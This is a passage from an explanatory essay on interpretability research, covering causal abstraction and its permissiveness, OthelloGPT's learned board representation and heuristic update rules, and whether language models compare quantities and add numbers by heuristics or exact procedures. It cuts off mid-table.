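Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. There are two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

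To find out whether a network does the same, researchers can use an interchange intervention, which replaces part of the network's activity with what that part did on another input. For example:

1. Give the network a star and a moon, then two suns. Only the second pair matches, so the answer is no.
2. Give it two suns, then a star and a moon, and record the activity that supposedly stands for the result of checking the second pair.
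3. Run the first input again, but insert the recorded activity.

If the labels are right, the network now proceeds as if neither pair matched, and its answer changes to yes. Researchers repeat this with many inputs and report how often the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

In a small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, two units together check whether two numbers x₁ and x₂ match. Their activations are f(x₁ − x₂) and f(x₂ − x₁), where f turns negative numbers into zero. The activations are 0 and 2 for the inputs (3, 5), 2 and 0 for (5, 3), and both 0 for (4, 4). The numbers match exactly when the two activations are equal. Neither unit shows this by itself, since the first is 0 for both (4, 4) and (3, 5). The level reply is right about this network, and interventions can confirm it.

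In networks that learned the puzzle from examples, Geiger and other researchers found no separate groups of units for the two checks. They could separate the checks after rotating the space of activations, which means measuring along new directions, each a weighted mixture of many units. A rotation only slightly relaxes Chalmers' demand for separate regions. How much further can researchers relax it before they could find the same computation in a rock by labelling its states?

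### Networks that never learned the task

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a restriction on the mapping, causal abstraction excludes almost nothing. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
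- The network is large enough, and its layers are arranged suitably, for the algorithm's variables to fit into it.
- The network solves the task.

Any algorithm for the task is therefore a causal abstraction of the network, at least for interventions that use activations from other inputs. Roughly, if the activations still identify the input, a complicated enough mapping can compute any variable the algorithm uses. Since each output has some activations that produce it, the mapping can also translate a changed variable back into activations that produce the answer the algorithm predicts.

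A network that represents every input differently is like the rock with scratches. Geiger and colleagues describe the theorem as an even stronger version of the arguments by Putnam and Searle, since it holds even under the causal conditions that were supposed to block those arguments. A sufficiently large network that adds correctly could be aligned with both the lookahead adder and the addition table, so we could not use the alignment to determine which procedure the network follows.

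Sutter and colleagues also tested how easily such mappings can be found in practice. They trained a small network on the puzzle with two pairs, then compared linear mappings with more flexible ones that were themselves neural networks. The alignment got much worse in the third layer with linear mappings, but was nearly perfect in every layer with flexible ones. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the most flexible mapping gave the predicted answer more than 80 per cent of the time, where guessing would give about 50.

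The results for language models were more extreme. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia, a family of language models with published versions from many stages of training. Flexible mappings reached 100 per cent in models with random weights. The mappings also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest models, which cannot do the task even after full training.

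An untrained model has no procedure for finding Juana, so the procedure must have come from the mapping. Sutter and colleagues also found that a mapping did badly on names that were not in its own training data, which supports this conclusion.

Linear mappings gave more sensible results. Their success rose with the model's own during training, and came close to perfect only in a fully trained model. But they sometimes did better than the model, which suggests that even a linear mapping can learn part of the task.

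*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) later confirmed this suspicion. The paper looked for an absurd rule in a language model, that a sentence takes "is" if its subject is a man and "are" if its subject is a woman. The model doesn't follow this rule, but one direction in its activations separates men from women, and another controls whether the verb is singular or plural. A linear mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation could connect the two directions, so that inserting activity from a sentence about a woman made "are" more likely.

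They found something similar for a rule that looks reasonable. The language model Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 per cent accuracy, and they used the same kind of mapping to find a variable for carrying the one. Replacing its value in 27 + 64 with its value in 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Such interventions worked well. But when the researchers deleted the two dimensions that the mapping used, accuracy fell only to 98.8 per cent, compared with 99.1 when they deleted two random ones. The model apparently adds without using this variable. The deletion is strong evidence but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

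### Choosing a mapping in advance

Before they look inside the network, defenders of the level reply therefore have to say which mappings they will accept. If they can widen the class of accepted mappings whenever a search fails, the theorem practically guarantees that they will eventually find a model. Critics who claim to find only heuristics also have to say in advance which mappings they will accept.

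Proofs that successful systems must contain models don't solve this problem because, as Geiger and colleagues point out, none of them restricts the mapping between the system and the model. These proofs include Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 theorem, published under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", and more recent results about capable agents. Li and colleagues add that Conant and Ashby's premises are very unlikely to hold in realistic settings.

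One reason to choose linear mappings is that each unit in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum, so a linear function reads only what such a unit could read in one step. This is a reason to expect linear representations, but some networks also have nonlinear ones. Researchers have found small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, that use the direction of their activity to represent a symbol and its size to represent the symbol's position in the sequence. A linear search would miss such a code, so a failed search doesn't prove that a network has no model.

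Sutter and colleagues see no general solution. They recommend linear mappings when there is independent reason to expect linear representations, and otherwise balancing a mapping's accuracy against its complexity. Their experiments also suggest trying the same class of mappings on an untrained copy of the network as a control. If the model appears there too, the search was too permissive.

Geiger and colleagues are willing to say that a network carries out an algorithm under any mapping, because even a strange mapping gives control over the network. But they argue that such a claim doesn't explain much unless it helps to predict behaviour on new inputs. Suppose a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces, and we say she checks each pair and compares the results. We should then expect her to solve it with arrows too, as long as she can tell up from down.

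There is some evidence that mappings can pass this test. Geiger and colleagues cite work on language models that judge whether a price lies between two others. Variables located with linear mappings helped predict whether a model would answer correctly when the question was varied, for instance by giving the prices in Turkish lira.

The tic-tac-toe table would fail any such test because it has no entries for a larger board or a changed rule. A network trained on a single board game may also fail, even if it represents that game's board perfectly. A more revealing experiment for such a network is to change the represented board to one that the moves could not have produced, and see whether the network's next move fits the new board.

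## A network trained on Othello moves

In 2022, researchers ran this experiment on a network trained on moves from the board game Othello. They changed the network's internal board to positions that no legal game could reach, and its predicted moves nearly always fitted the changed boards. In 2024, another group examined how the network works out the board, and reported that it uses many small rules that are sometimes wrong. People cite the first result as evidence of a world model and the second as evidence of a bag of heuristics. Both results can be correct, because a network can work out the board with imperfect rules and still use that board to predict moves.

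### The game and the network

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. All the trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move misses a turn. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

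A game starts with four discs in the centre, so it has at most 60 moves. In the diagram, B and W are the starting discs and * marks Black's legal moves.

```
     3  4  5  6
C    .  .  *  .
D    .  B  W  *
E    *  W  B  .
F    .  *  .  .
```

Black can open on C5, for example, because this traps the white disc on D5 between C5 and the black disc on E5. The trapped disc then turns black, and it may change colour many more times. A list of the moves shows directly which squares are occupied, but to find out the colour of the disc on each square, you have to follow the flips.

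In *Emergent world representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, OthelloGPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. It has 8 layers and about 25 million weights and biases. It receives a game as a list of squares and predicts the next one. Each of the 60 playable squares is a separate token, and nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to B4 or that there is a board at all. Since the moves in the training games are random, the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability. The network therefore had to learn which moves are legal, but not which are good.

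The network's most probable move was illegal in 0.01 per cent of cases, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on data that excluded every game opening on C5, a quarter of all possible games. This copy's error rate was 0.02 per cent on games that were not in its training data.

### A board inside the network

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20 per cent of squares in every layer, not much better than the error rate of about 27 per cent on an untrained copy of the network. Nonlinear probes, which have an extra layer, were wrong about only 1.7 per cent of squares in the network's best layer, compared with more than 25 per cent on the untrained copy.

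As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a nonlinear probe might itself compute the board. The result for the untrained copy makes this less likely, because the same kind of probe couldn't compute the board from activations that only preserved the moves. But the probe might still have finished a calculation that the network had started.

The interventions were stronger evidence. Suppose Black can play on F3 only because this would trap a white disc on F4 between F3 and a black disc on F5. If researchers change the activations so that the probe classifies F4 as black, F3 should no longer be among the network's predicted moves. Li and colleagues made 2,000 such changes, half of which produced boards that no legal game could reach. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the changed board, counting each missing legal move and each illegal prediction as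 an error.

| | Errors without the change | Errors after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The second row shows that the network almost perfectly predicted the right moves for boards that no game produces. It could not have got those moves from a list of memorised games.

Li and colleagues had to change the activations in five layers to get the best results. Their later paper on world models compares a transformer's activations to scratch paper, on which several layers gradually write the board while other calculations already use what is there. If researchers change only one layer, later layers can restore information about the original board.

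Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why the linear probes had failed. The network represents each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of as black or white. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly. To recover a disc's colour, a probe has to combine this label with whose turn it is, because a disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or if it is "yours" and White is to move. This is the negation of XOR, which a linear probe can't compute.

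Linear probes also made interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding one fixed set of numbers to the activations in each layer, instead of adjusting the activations in many small steps. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They also found a linear representation of which discs the latest move had flipped. Removing the representation of one flip reduced the errors, measured against the board without that flip, from 1.69 to 0.49.

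A high probe score can be misleading if most of the board is easy to guess. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calculated that one could predict the squares with about 81 per cent accuracy without following any flips, using only facts such as who first played on a square and how long ago. The old linear probes for black and white scored about 75 per cent in Garg's test, so they gave no evidence of anything beyond where the players had put their discs. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 98.6 per cent, closing 92 per cent of the gap between 81 and 100. Garg adds that a method that approximated the flips with heuristics would score higher than 81 per cent, which would raise the baseline.

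Several types of network learn to represent the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2. They matched the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, with up to 99 per cent accuracy, and found that different models had learned very similar features.

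The training games matter, though. Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 140,000 championship games, and its top move was illegal 5.17 per cent of the time. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a later test of such a network by Vafa and colleagues. Two different openings can lead to the same board, but the network sometimes predicted a move after one and rejected it after the other. When the testers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced became invalid. The network trained on random games did not have this problem.

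Even that network does not always need the board. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which the probes had all 64 squares right with the earliest at which the predicted moves were right. From about move 30 onwards, the moves were sometimes right at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. Late in the game, most empty squares may be legal moves, so a simpler rule might be enough. But changing the network's internal board in the second half of the game still changed its predictions, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network seems to use both the board and some shortcut.

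### The rule for A4

These experiments did not show how the network gets from the moves to the board, or from the board to the legal moves. In 2024, four researchers published an interim report on both steps. Their best guess was that the network computes the board with many independent heuristics, but they could not rule out that it had also learned a single compact algorithm.

Their main example involves four squares in one column: A4 on the edge of the board, and B4, C4 and D4 below it. The rule is:

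*If A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".*

The network now represents the board from the other player's point of view, so "yours" is the right label for the discs of the player who has just moved. One neuron in the second layer makes the shift. A neuron in the first layer switches that neuron off if B4 is empty, using information from three attention heads about earlier moves.

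The rule checks whether B4 and C4 are occupied, but not which player's discs are on them. In the table, X is the player who has just played on A4 and O is the opponent.

| B4, C4, D4 before the move | Correct result | Result according to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| O, O, X | X, X, X | X, X, X |
| O, X, O | X, X, O | X, X, X |
| O, O, empty | O, O, empty | X, X, X |
| empty, O, X | empty, O, X | no change |

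In the first row, the rule gives the same result as the laws of the game. In the second row, it is wrong about D4. In the third row, X has no disc at the other end of the line, so the move on A4 flips nothing in this column and must be legal for some other reason. The rule is therefore wrong about all three squares in that case.

*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a note that accompanies the report, describes how the neuron behaved in 50 games. It stayed off in the six games where B4 or C4 was empty, and came on in the other 44. In 37 of those (84 per cent), the rule was right about both squares, which belonged to the player who had just moved. In the other seven, the neuron pushed the network towards the wrong owner for at least one square. The network took more layers to settle on the right owner in these games, but it always did so by the fifth.

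The rule also has limited influence. The note examines one move after which the network's label for C4 changed from uncertain to "yours", and attributes 20 to 25 per cent of the change to the rule. Two more neurons contributed, and both also push several squares in that column towards "yours".

According to the report, the rule does not carry over to other positions on the board, such as the next column, though it gives no figures for this. The investigators left it to future work to check whether the network computes the rest of the board with similar rules. They did look at the board as a whole, and found that the probes' readings for individual squares often went up and down over the first five layers before settling, as we would expect if many rules contributed to the network's estimate of each square and some of them were wrong.

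The errors of the A4 rule don't spread, because later steps reduce them, as in the stable heat rule.

### From the board to the legal moves

For the second step, the researchers listed all 1,036 patterns on the board that can make a move legal. Each pattern is a straight line with an empty square, then one or more of the opponent's discs, then one of the player's own. The researchers then looked for neurons that were active exactly when one of the patterns for a particular move was present.

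They measured the match with the F1 score, which is 1 if a neuron never misses a pattern and never gives a false alarm. Across 60,000 board positions, 610 neurons scored above 0.99. Such neurons in the fifth to seventh layers alone covered 75.2 per cent of all the patterns. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 raised coverage to 90.6 per cent.

These figures may understate the match. The total of 1,036 includes 76 patterns that can never make a move legal, because they start from one of the four centre squares, which are never empty. That leaves 960 usable patterns. If the percentages are shares of 1,036, the neurons covered about 81 per cent of the usable patterns by the strict standard and 98 per cent by the looser one.

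The researchers also switched these neurons off. In the fourth to seventh layers, switching off a neuron lowered the probability of its own move by 1.5 percentage points on average and changed the probabilities of other moves by only 0.03 points. The effect on its own move is modest, since each move should have a probability of about 10 per cent when ten are legal. In the last layer, switching off a neuron raised its move's probability by 15 points on average. The researchers think these last-layer neurons lower the probability of moves that would otherwise get too much, since the network has to give all legal moves an equal share.

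Other neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played. This number helps predict which moves are legal, because corners and edges are impossible to reach in the first few moves and more likely to be legal later. Relying on it is a heuristic in the ordinary sense, because it makes a move more or less probable without checking whether that move is legal.

### Later tests of the rules

In a follow-up, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025), two of the report's investigators and three others automated the search for rules. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board that predicts how active the neuron is. In the sixth layer, trees with at most four questions in a row explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The researchers think the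 other neurons probably take part in more distributed calculations, or don't follow rules at all.

They then went through whole layers, replacing each neuron that its tree described well with the tree's predictions. The network still predicted legal moves accurately, whereas removing the same neurons sharply reduced its accuracy. The trees therefore capture much of what these neurons contribute.

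A second experiment tested individual patterns. Singh and colleagues switched off all the neurons that their trees associated with one pattern that can make a given move legal, such as a particular diagonal. They did this in positions where that pattern made the move legal and in others where a different line did. For squares outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7 per cent of the first group and 0.76 per cent of the second. The neurons are therefore specific to their patterns. But in most positions the move kept much of its probability, so the network must have other ways to recognise that it is legal.

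*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a 2025 post based on a bachelor's thesis, had less success with the first step. Its author defined rules for flipping discs, each specifying a direction, a number of discs to flip and the disc at the far end, and classified neurons by which rules they seemed to follow. For each move, the author then fixed every neuron at its average activity except those whose rules applied. If single neurons carried out these rules, the right discs should still have flipped in the network's representation. In most layers, the result was no better than when every neuron was fixed. It was better only in later layers, where so many neurons counted as relevant that most of the network was still working normally.

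The author calls this mild evidence against the view that individual neurons follow rules people can interpret. It is mild because the experiment covered only one set of rules (which did not include the A4 rule), used a loose standard for matching neurons to rules, and, as the author admits, might have contained a programming error.

The two follow-ups are compatible. Singh and colleagues found most of their rule-following neurons in the sixth and seventh layers, which mainly predict legal moves. The failed experiment was about flipping discs, which is part of computing the board. Single neurons may follow clear rules mostly when the network predicts legal moves, while computing the board depends on groups of neurons that nobody has yet described well. If so, "a bag of independent heuristics" would be too neat a description of how the network computes the board. But a failure to find rules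 in single neurons isn't evidence of a compact algorithm.

### Having a board and computing it

Much of the dispute about OthelloGPT runs together two questions:

1. Does the network hold a representation of the board and use it to predict moves?
2. Does it compute that representation by a compact procedure?

The network trained on random games does have a model of the board. Simple probes can read the board from its activations much more accurately than from the list of moves. Changing the represented board changes the network's predictions to match, even for boards that no game could produce. In the terms of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, the model is learned and causal. The network also uses shortcuts late in the game, so the model is not its only method.

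The level reply correctly answers the objection that a network made of small rules can't have a model of the board. The A4 rule changes the recorded owners of B4, C4 and D4. A rule for updating a board is not an alternative to having one, just as a rule for updating the temperature of a cell isn't an alternative to simulating heat. But the level reply establishes only that the network could have a board, and we know that it does from the probes and interventions.

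The level reply leaves the second question open, as it does for the adder and the addition table. The evidence that the rules are unreliable comes from the A4 rule, which ignores who owns the discs, apparently has no counterpart elsewhere on the board, and needs correction from other rules.

The network's errors also suggest that it uses a collection of partial rules rather than an exact procedure. Garg found that its top move was illegal in 0.06 per cent of positions overall, but in 1.33 per cent of positions just after a player had missed a turn. The input doesn't mark missed turns, so the network has to infer them from the board. An exact procedure would do this without difficulty, while a collection of rules that mostly relies on players alternating would sometimes fail. Cao and colleagues measured the total probability that the network gives to illegal moves, which is a stricter test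 than checking only its top move. This probability rose during the game and reached 7.1 per cent at move 58, whereas a short program for the rules of Othello would always give illegal moves zero probability.

Evidence from one neuron and a small set of errors can't settle how the network computes the whole board, but it makes a compact, exact procedure seem unlikely for the first step. The second step is more orderly, since the network has neurons that almost perfectly detect most of the patterns that make a move legal.

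### Eight layers for sixty moves

People who read the 2024 report suggested that a transformer of this size might not be able to do much better. The obvious procedure for Othello goes through the game one move at a time:

board after move *t* = update(board after move *t* − 1, move *t*).

Updating the board one move at a time takes 60 sequential updates for a full game. The network has only 8 layers, which it must also use to predict the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues note that a transformer can't apply an update repeatedly within a single prediction unless it has a layer for each move.

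The network can't save time by reusing finished boards from earlier moves, because each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced. If the board after move 29 is finished in the sixth layer, the calculation for move 30 can't use it before the seventh, when the board after move 30 should already be finished. In the earlier layers, it can use only a rough draft of the previous boards. A commenter on the report concluded that the network has to work with guesses that are "probably true based on heuristics, but not necessarily true".

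The 2025 post found something that looks like this. Most of the network's attention heads attend either to the moves of the player about to move or to the opponent's. The author proposed that they copy each disc's colour from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. In one example, the draft board after move 18 had the wrong colour for D3, which had flipped at move 16. The network could correct the mistake by also copying from move 16. This account predicted the attention layers' effect on the colours of occupied squares with 82 per cent accuracy, and up to 97 per cent for some layers and squares. The author regards the account as a rough approximation.

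Results from smaller networks are also consistent with the argument from depth. Chiu, Hazineh and Zhang found a linear representation of the board even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head, and a stronger one in deeper networks. One layer is not enough to work through a game move by move, so that network must have approximated the board another way.

However, a procedure that looks sequential may have an exact parallel version, as carrying does in the lookahead adder. That version works because what each place does with a carry is easy to summarise. The effect of an Othello move is much harder to summarise, since the discs it flips depend on who owns all the others in its lines. Two of the commenters had looked for a more systematic method that would fit into the network and hadn't found one, though one of them said they hadn't thought very hard about it. Neither offered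 a proof that no such method exists.

The argument from depth also applies only to the first step. Once the board is available, the network can check every line from every empty square at the same time, because no check depends on another. This may be why the second step looks much more orderly than the first.

If the argument is right, the A4 rule is weaker evidence of what training tends to produce in general. The rule would be a reasonable way to handle up to 60 moves with 8 layers. A network with more layers, or one that could write down the board after each move and read it back, might learn the exact procedure. But the argument only explains why the network would use heuristics, and they would still be heuristics. If an engineer built the shortcut adder because there was no room for a better one, it would still get 7 + 1 wrong.

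### What would count as a short description

The network's rules would pass the test of uniformity most simply if it reused one rule across the board. For example, the A4 rule could become:

*If a player has just moved on an edge square, and the next two squares inwards are occupied, shift the next three squares inwards towards "yours".*

With eight squares along each of the four edges, this sentence would generate 32 rules. It would still be a heuristic, because it would ignore who owned the discs. We could make it exact by using the game's own condition, that the line contains one or more of the opponent's discs followed by one of the player's own. That version would generate everything needed to update the board if we applied it to every square in all eight directions. The network could have a separate neuron for each case and still count as uniform, just as the adder does with a separate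 gate for each place.

Parts of the network do reuse a rule in this way. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, another note that accompanies the report, describes how the network tracks occupied squares. The token for each move marks that square as occupied, and attention heads in the first layer pass this information to later moves. The report adds that every square has its own neuron in the first layer that detects a move there. The rule "a square is occupied if someone has played on it" describes the whole mechanism, and it works because an occupied square never becomes empty again.

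The neurons that detect legal moves are a less clear case. A one-sentence rule about lines of discs generates all 1,036 patterns, so someone who had seen only the neurons for the top half of the board could predict most of the patterns in the bottom half. But a single neuron often covers several patterns, and nobody has reported a rule for which patterns share a neuron. A full description would have to list these groupings, along with the neurons in the last layer that reduce a move's probability and those that respond to the move number.

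The network's representation of the board can also be described compactly. Linear probes use 192 separate directions, one for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares, and treat "B4 is mine" and "C4 is mine" as unrelated facts. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) replaced these directions with one code for each square, one code for each state, and a common way to combine them. This took 56,582 numbers instead of 98,304 and was still 99 per cent accurate. A standard compression method with about as many numbers reached only 85 per cent. The codes for neighbouring squares also tended to be similar, although the training data does not specify which squares are neighbours. When the researchers used the codes to change the represented board, the predicted moves changed as expected, with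 almost no errors.

Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network uses these separate codes, and they did not study how it updates the board. The board's format could have a short description even if the rules for filling it in form a long, untidy list. The main evidence that those rules have no short description is still the A4 rule and the report's statement that it does not carry over to other positions.

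Researchers could test this more directly by taking each rule they find and looking for its counterparts in other columns and along the other edges. They would have to check combinations of neurons as well as single ones, since the network might spread the same rule over different neurons in different places. The investigators also suggested training networks of several sizes. They suspected that OthelloGPT has room to memorise many separate rules because it is much too large for its task; a network of the same size can learn chess. A smaller network might have to share rules between positions, but it would need enough layers, because a small, shallow one might have to approximate the board even more crudely.

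## Language models that compare and add quantities

OthelloGPT can compute its board with heuristics and then use that board to predict moves, so "heuristics" and "world model" describe different steps. The two descriptions compete when researchers use both to explain the same answers. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) compares two such explanations using questions like "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The number 110 is larger than 1.2, but a metre is larger than a centimetre, so the right answer depends on both the numbers and the units. The paper concludes that simple cues explain the models' answers better than exact conversion to a common unit does.

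### The quantity margin

Let r₁ and r₂ be the two numbers, and s₁ and s₂ the sizes of their units in metres. Sasaki and colleagues measure how close a comparison is by its quantity margin,

margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂),

with logarithms to base 10, so that a difference of 1 is a factor of ten. The left quantity is larger if the margin is positive, and the right one if it is negative. For 110 cm and 1.2 m,

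margin = (2.04 − 0.08) + (−2 − 0) = 1.96 − 2 = −0.04.

The number 110 is almost two powers of ten larger than 1.2, but a metre is exactly two powers of ten larger than a centimetre, so 1.2 m is slightly larger than 110 cm.

The researchers tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The questions covered metric and imperial lengths, metric masses, and mixtures of metric and imperial units, with numbers from 0.001 to 10,000. Every model was accurate when the margin was far from zero and much less accurate when it was near zero. This alone is weak evidence of heuristics, because any imprecise method, such as comparing the lengths of two sticks by eye, does worst on close cases.

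### Predicting the answers

Sasaki and colleagues measured how strongly a model favoured one answer over the other by taking the average log-probability per token it gave to the left quantity and subtracting the average for the right quantity. To find out what the answers depend on, they fitted linear formulas that predicted this preference from different kinds of information, using 20,000 questions, and tested the formulas on 5,000 others.

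The table gives the share of the variation in Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences that each formula explained for metric lengths. A score of 1 means the formula predicts perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average. Close questions have a margin between −0.2 and 0.2, so the larger quantity is at most about 1.6 times the smaller.

| Information in the formula | All questions | Close questions |
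|---|---|---|
| Exact margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both quantities, converted to one unit | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Number difference and unit difference | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Signs of the two differences | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| All heuristic cues | 0.886 | 0.687 |

The signs show only which number is larger and which unit is larger. They are the same for 110 cm versus 1.2 m as for 130 cm versus 1.2 m, although the right answer changes. Even so, they predicted the model's preferences better than the exact margin did. The reported figures also imply that a formula using both scored about 0.826 on all questions, so the margin added almost nothing.

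### Whether the comparison is fair

The exact margin is at a disadvantage here because its formula is linear, so a margin of 4 must produce a preference twenty times as strong as a margin of 0.2 does. A system that always picked the larger quantity with full confidence would instead have a preference of 1 for every positive margin and −1 for every negative one.

A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how the straight line would do on such a perfect system. Suppose the margins m are spread evenly between −6 and 6. The average of |m| is then 3 and the average of m² is 12, so the best line has

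slope = 3/12 = 0.25 and score = 3²/12 = 0.75.

On close questions, this line never predicts a preference stronger than 0.05, although the true preference is always 1 or −1, and it scores only about 0.05. A line fitted only to the close questions would score 0.75, but Sasaki and colleagues fitted each formula once, to questions of all margins.

Even a perfect system would therefore score about 0.75 and 0.05, not far from the reported 0.690 and 0.022, so the very low score on close questions is almost no evidence against an exact rule. It would have been fairer to compare the signs of the two differences with the sign of the exact margin, which none of the formulas used.

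The score of 0.763 for the signs is much better evidence. The signs would predict only some of a perfect system's answers to close questions. When both quantities have the same unit, the one with the larger number is always larger, so the signs predict the answer. When the units differ, the larger number has to come with the smaller unit, or the quantities would not be close. Either quantity may then be larger, and the signs don't help. If the numbers are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and all pairs of units are equally common, about 39 per cent of close questions use the same unit for both quantities. The signs could then score at most about 0.39 for a perfect system, roughly half their score for Qwen3-4B-Base.

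The model therefore doesn't apply the exact rule with full confidence. But it might use a correct procedure that becomes unreliable when it has to convert units. Such a model would have strong preferences when the units match and weak, scattered ones when they differ, and the signs would predict that pattern well too. Questions about close quantities in different units could distinguish the two explanations. A model that relies on the signs should lean consistently towards the larger number or towards the larger unit, whereas an unreliable converter should make mistakes in both directions.

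The result also depends on the units. When the researchers mixed metric and imperial lengths, the signs scored −0.060 on close questions, which is worse than guessing the average. A likely reason is that the sign shows only which unit is larger. It is the same for a yard and a metre as for a millimetre and a kilometre, although a yard is only about 9 per cent shorter than a metre. The full set of heuristic cues still scored 0.636.

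### Changing the differences inside the model

Sasaki and colleagues also ran interchange interventions, using linear mappings to look for the number difference and the unit difference in the model's activations. They gave the model one question, inserted the number difference from a second question and the unit difference from a third, and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. When they intervened at the last token of the second unit, it did so in 88 to 94 per cent of cases in the four layers for which they give exact figures, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

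Repeating the experiment with other variables, such as the two quantities converted to a common unit, worked less well in every layer reported. The model apparently compares number with number and unit with unit, instead of converting each quantity first.

However, these interventions are not evidence for heuristics over an exact rule. To decide which answer the model should give, the researchers added the two inserted differences, which gives the exact margin, and checked whether the sum was positive. People can also compare quantities exactly without converting them, by noting that 110 is about 92 times 1.2 but a metre is 100 times a centimetre. The interventions are evidence about which intermediate results the model uses, while the evidence that it uses them crudely comes from the regressions and the model's mistakes.

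These results are all for immediate answers. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, often converted units correctly. When asked to compare 4.597 cm and 46.431 mm, it wrote that 4.597 cm is 45.97 mm and chose 46.431 mm. On a much easier question, it also wrote that one length was obviously larger.

### Heuristics as a high-level description

In an appendix, Sasaki and colleagues define a heuristic as a comparison rule, based on simple cues, that gives the wrong answer for at least one pair of quantities. They use "bag of heuristics" to mean an explanation of the model's preference as a weighted sum of such cues. They call this a high-level account in the sense of causal abstraction, and add that their methods do not uniquely identify the mechanism inside the model.

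It would be a mistake to use the level reply here and say that the heuristics are merely how the model implements exact comparison. The two are rival explanations at the same level, Marr's middle one, and they predict different answers. "The left number is larger" doesn't describe a neuron or a weight. To find the number difference, the researchers had to search for a pattern across many units, and they tested it by changing it, as others had tested OthelloGPT's board. The two explanations are like Jones's and Brown's descriptions of the same dots, except that researchers can also look inside the model that produced the answers.

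The appendix also shows that the two accounts can be hard to tell apart. The number difference and the unit difference are each heuristics on their own, but adding them with equal weights gives the exact margin. By these definitions, a perfect comparer could also be a weighted sum of heuristics. Whether the sum is exact depends on how much detail the cues preserve and whether their weights are right.

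### Two accounts of addition

Researchers have a similar dispute about how language models add. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four models, including Llama3-8B and the older open models GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They looked for the neurons that mattered most when a model answered short problems such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of the layers that produce the answer were enough to preserve most of the model's performance.

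Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of the numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, or when the result had a particular remainder. The researchers drew up a list of such patterns and matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one. They counted a neuron as a match if more than 60 per cent of the relevant problems overlapped.

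They then switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on problems with that pattern fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other problems fell by less. Each pattern adds a little support for the right answer, but none is enough alone. The problems that the model got wrong had slightly more matching neurons on average, so the errors did not come from a shortage of heuristics, but those neurons gave the right answer less support in total. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor pure memorisation.

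Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They found that the models represent a number by its position on several dials at once, together with a component that grows steadily with the number. The dials go round once every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. On a dial with period T, the number a is at the angle 360° × a/T, so adding two numbers means adding their angles. Researchers call this procedure the Clock algorithm. It adds 36 and 59 like this:

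| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
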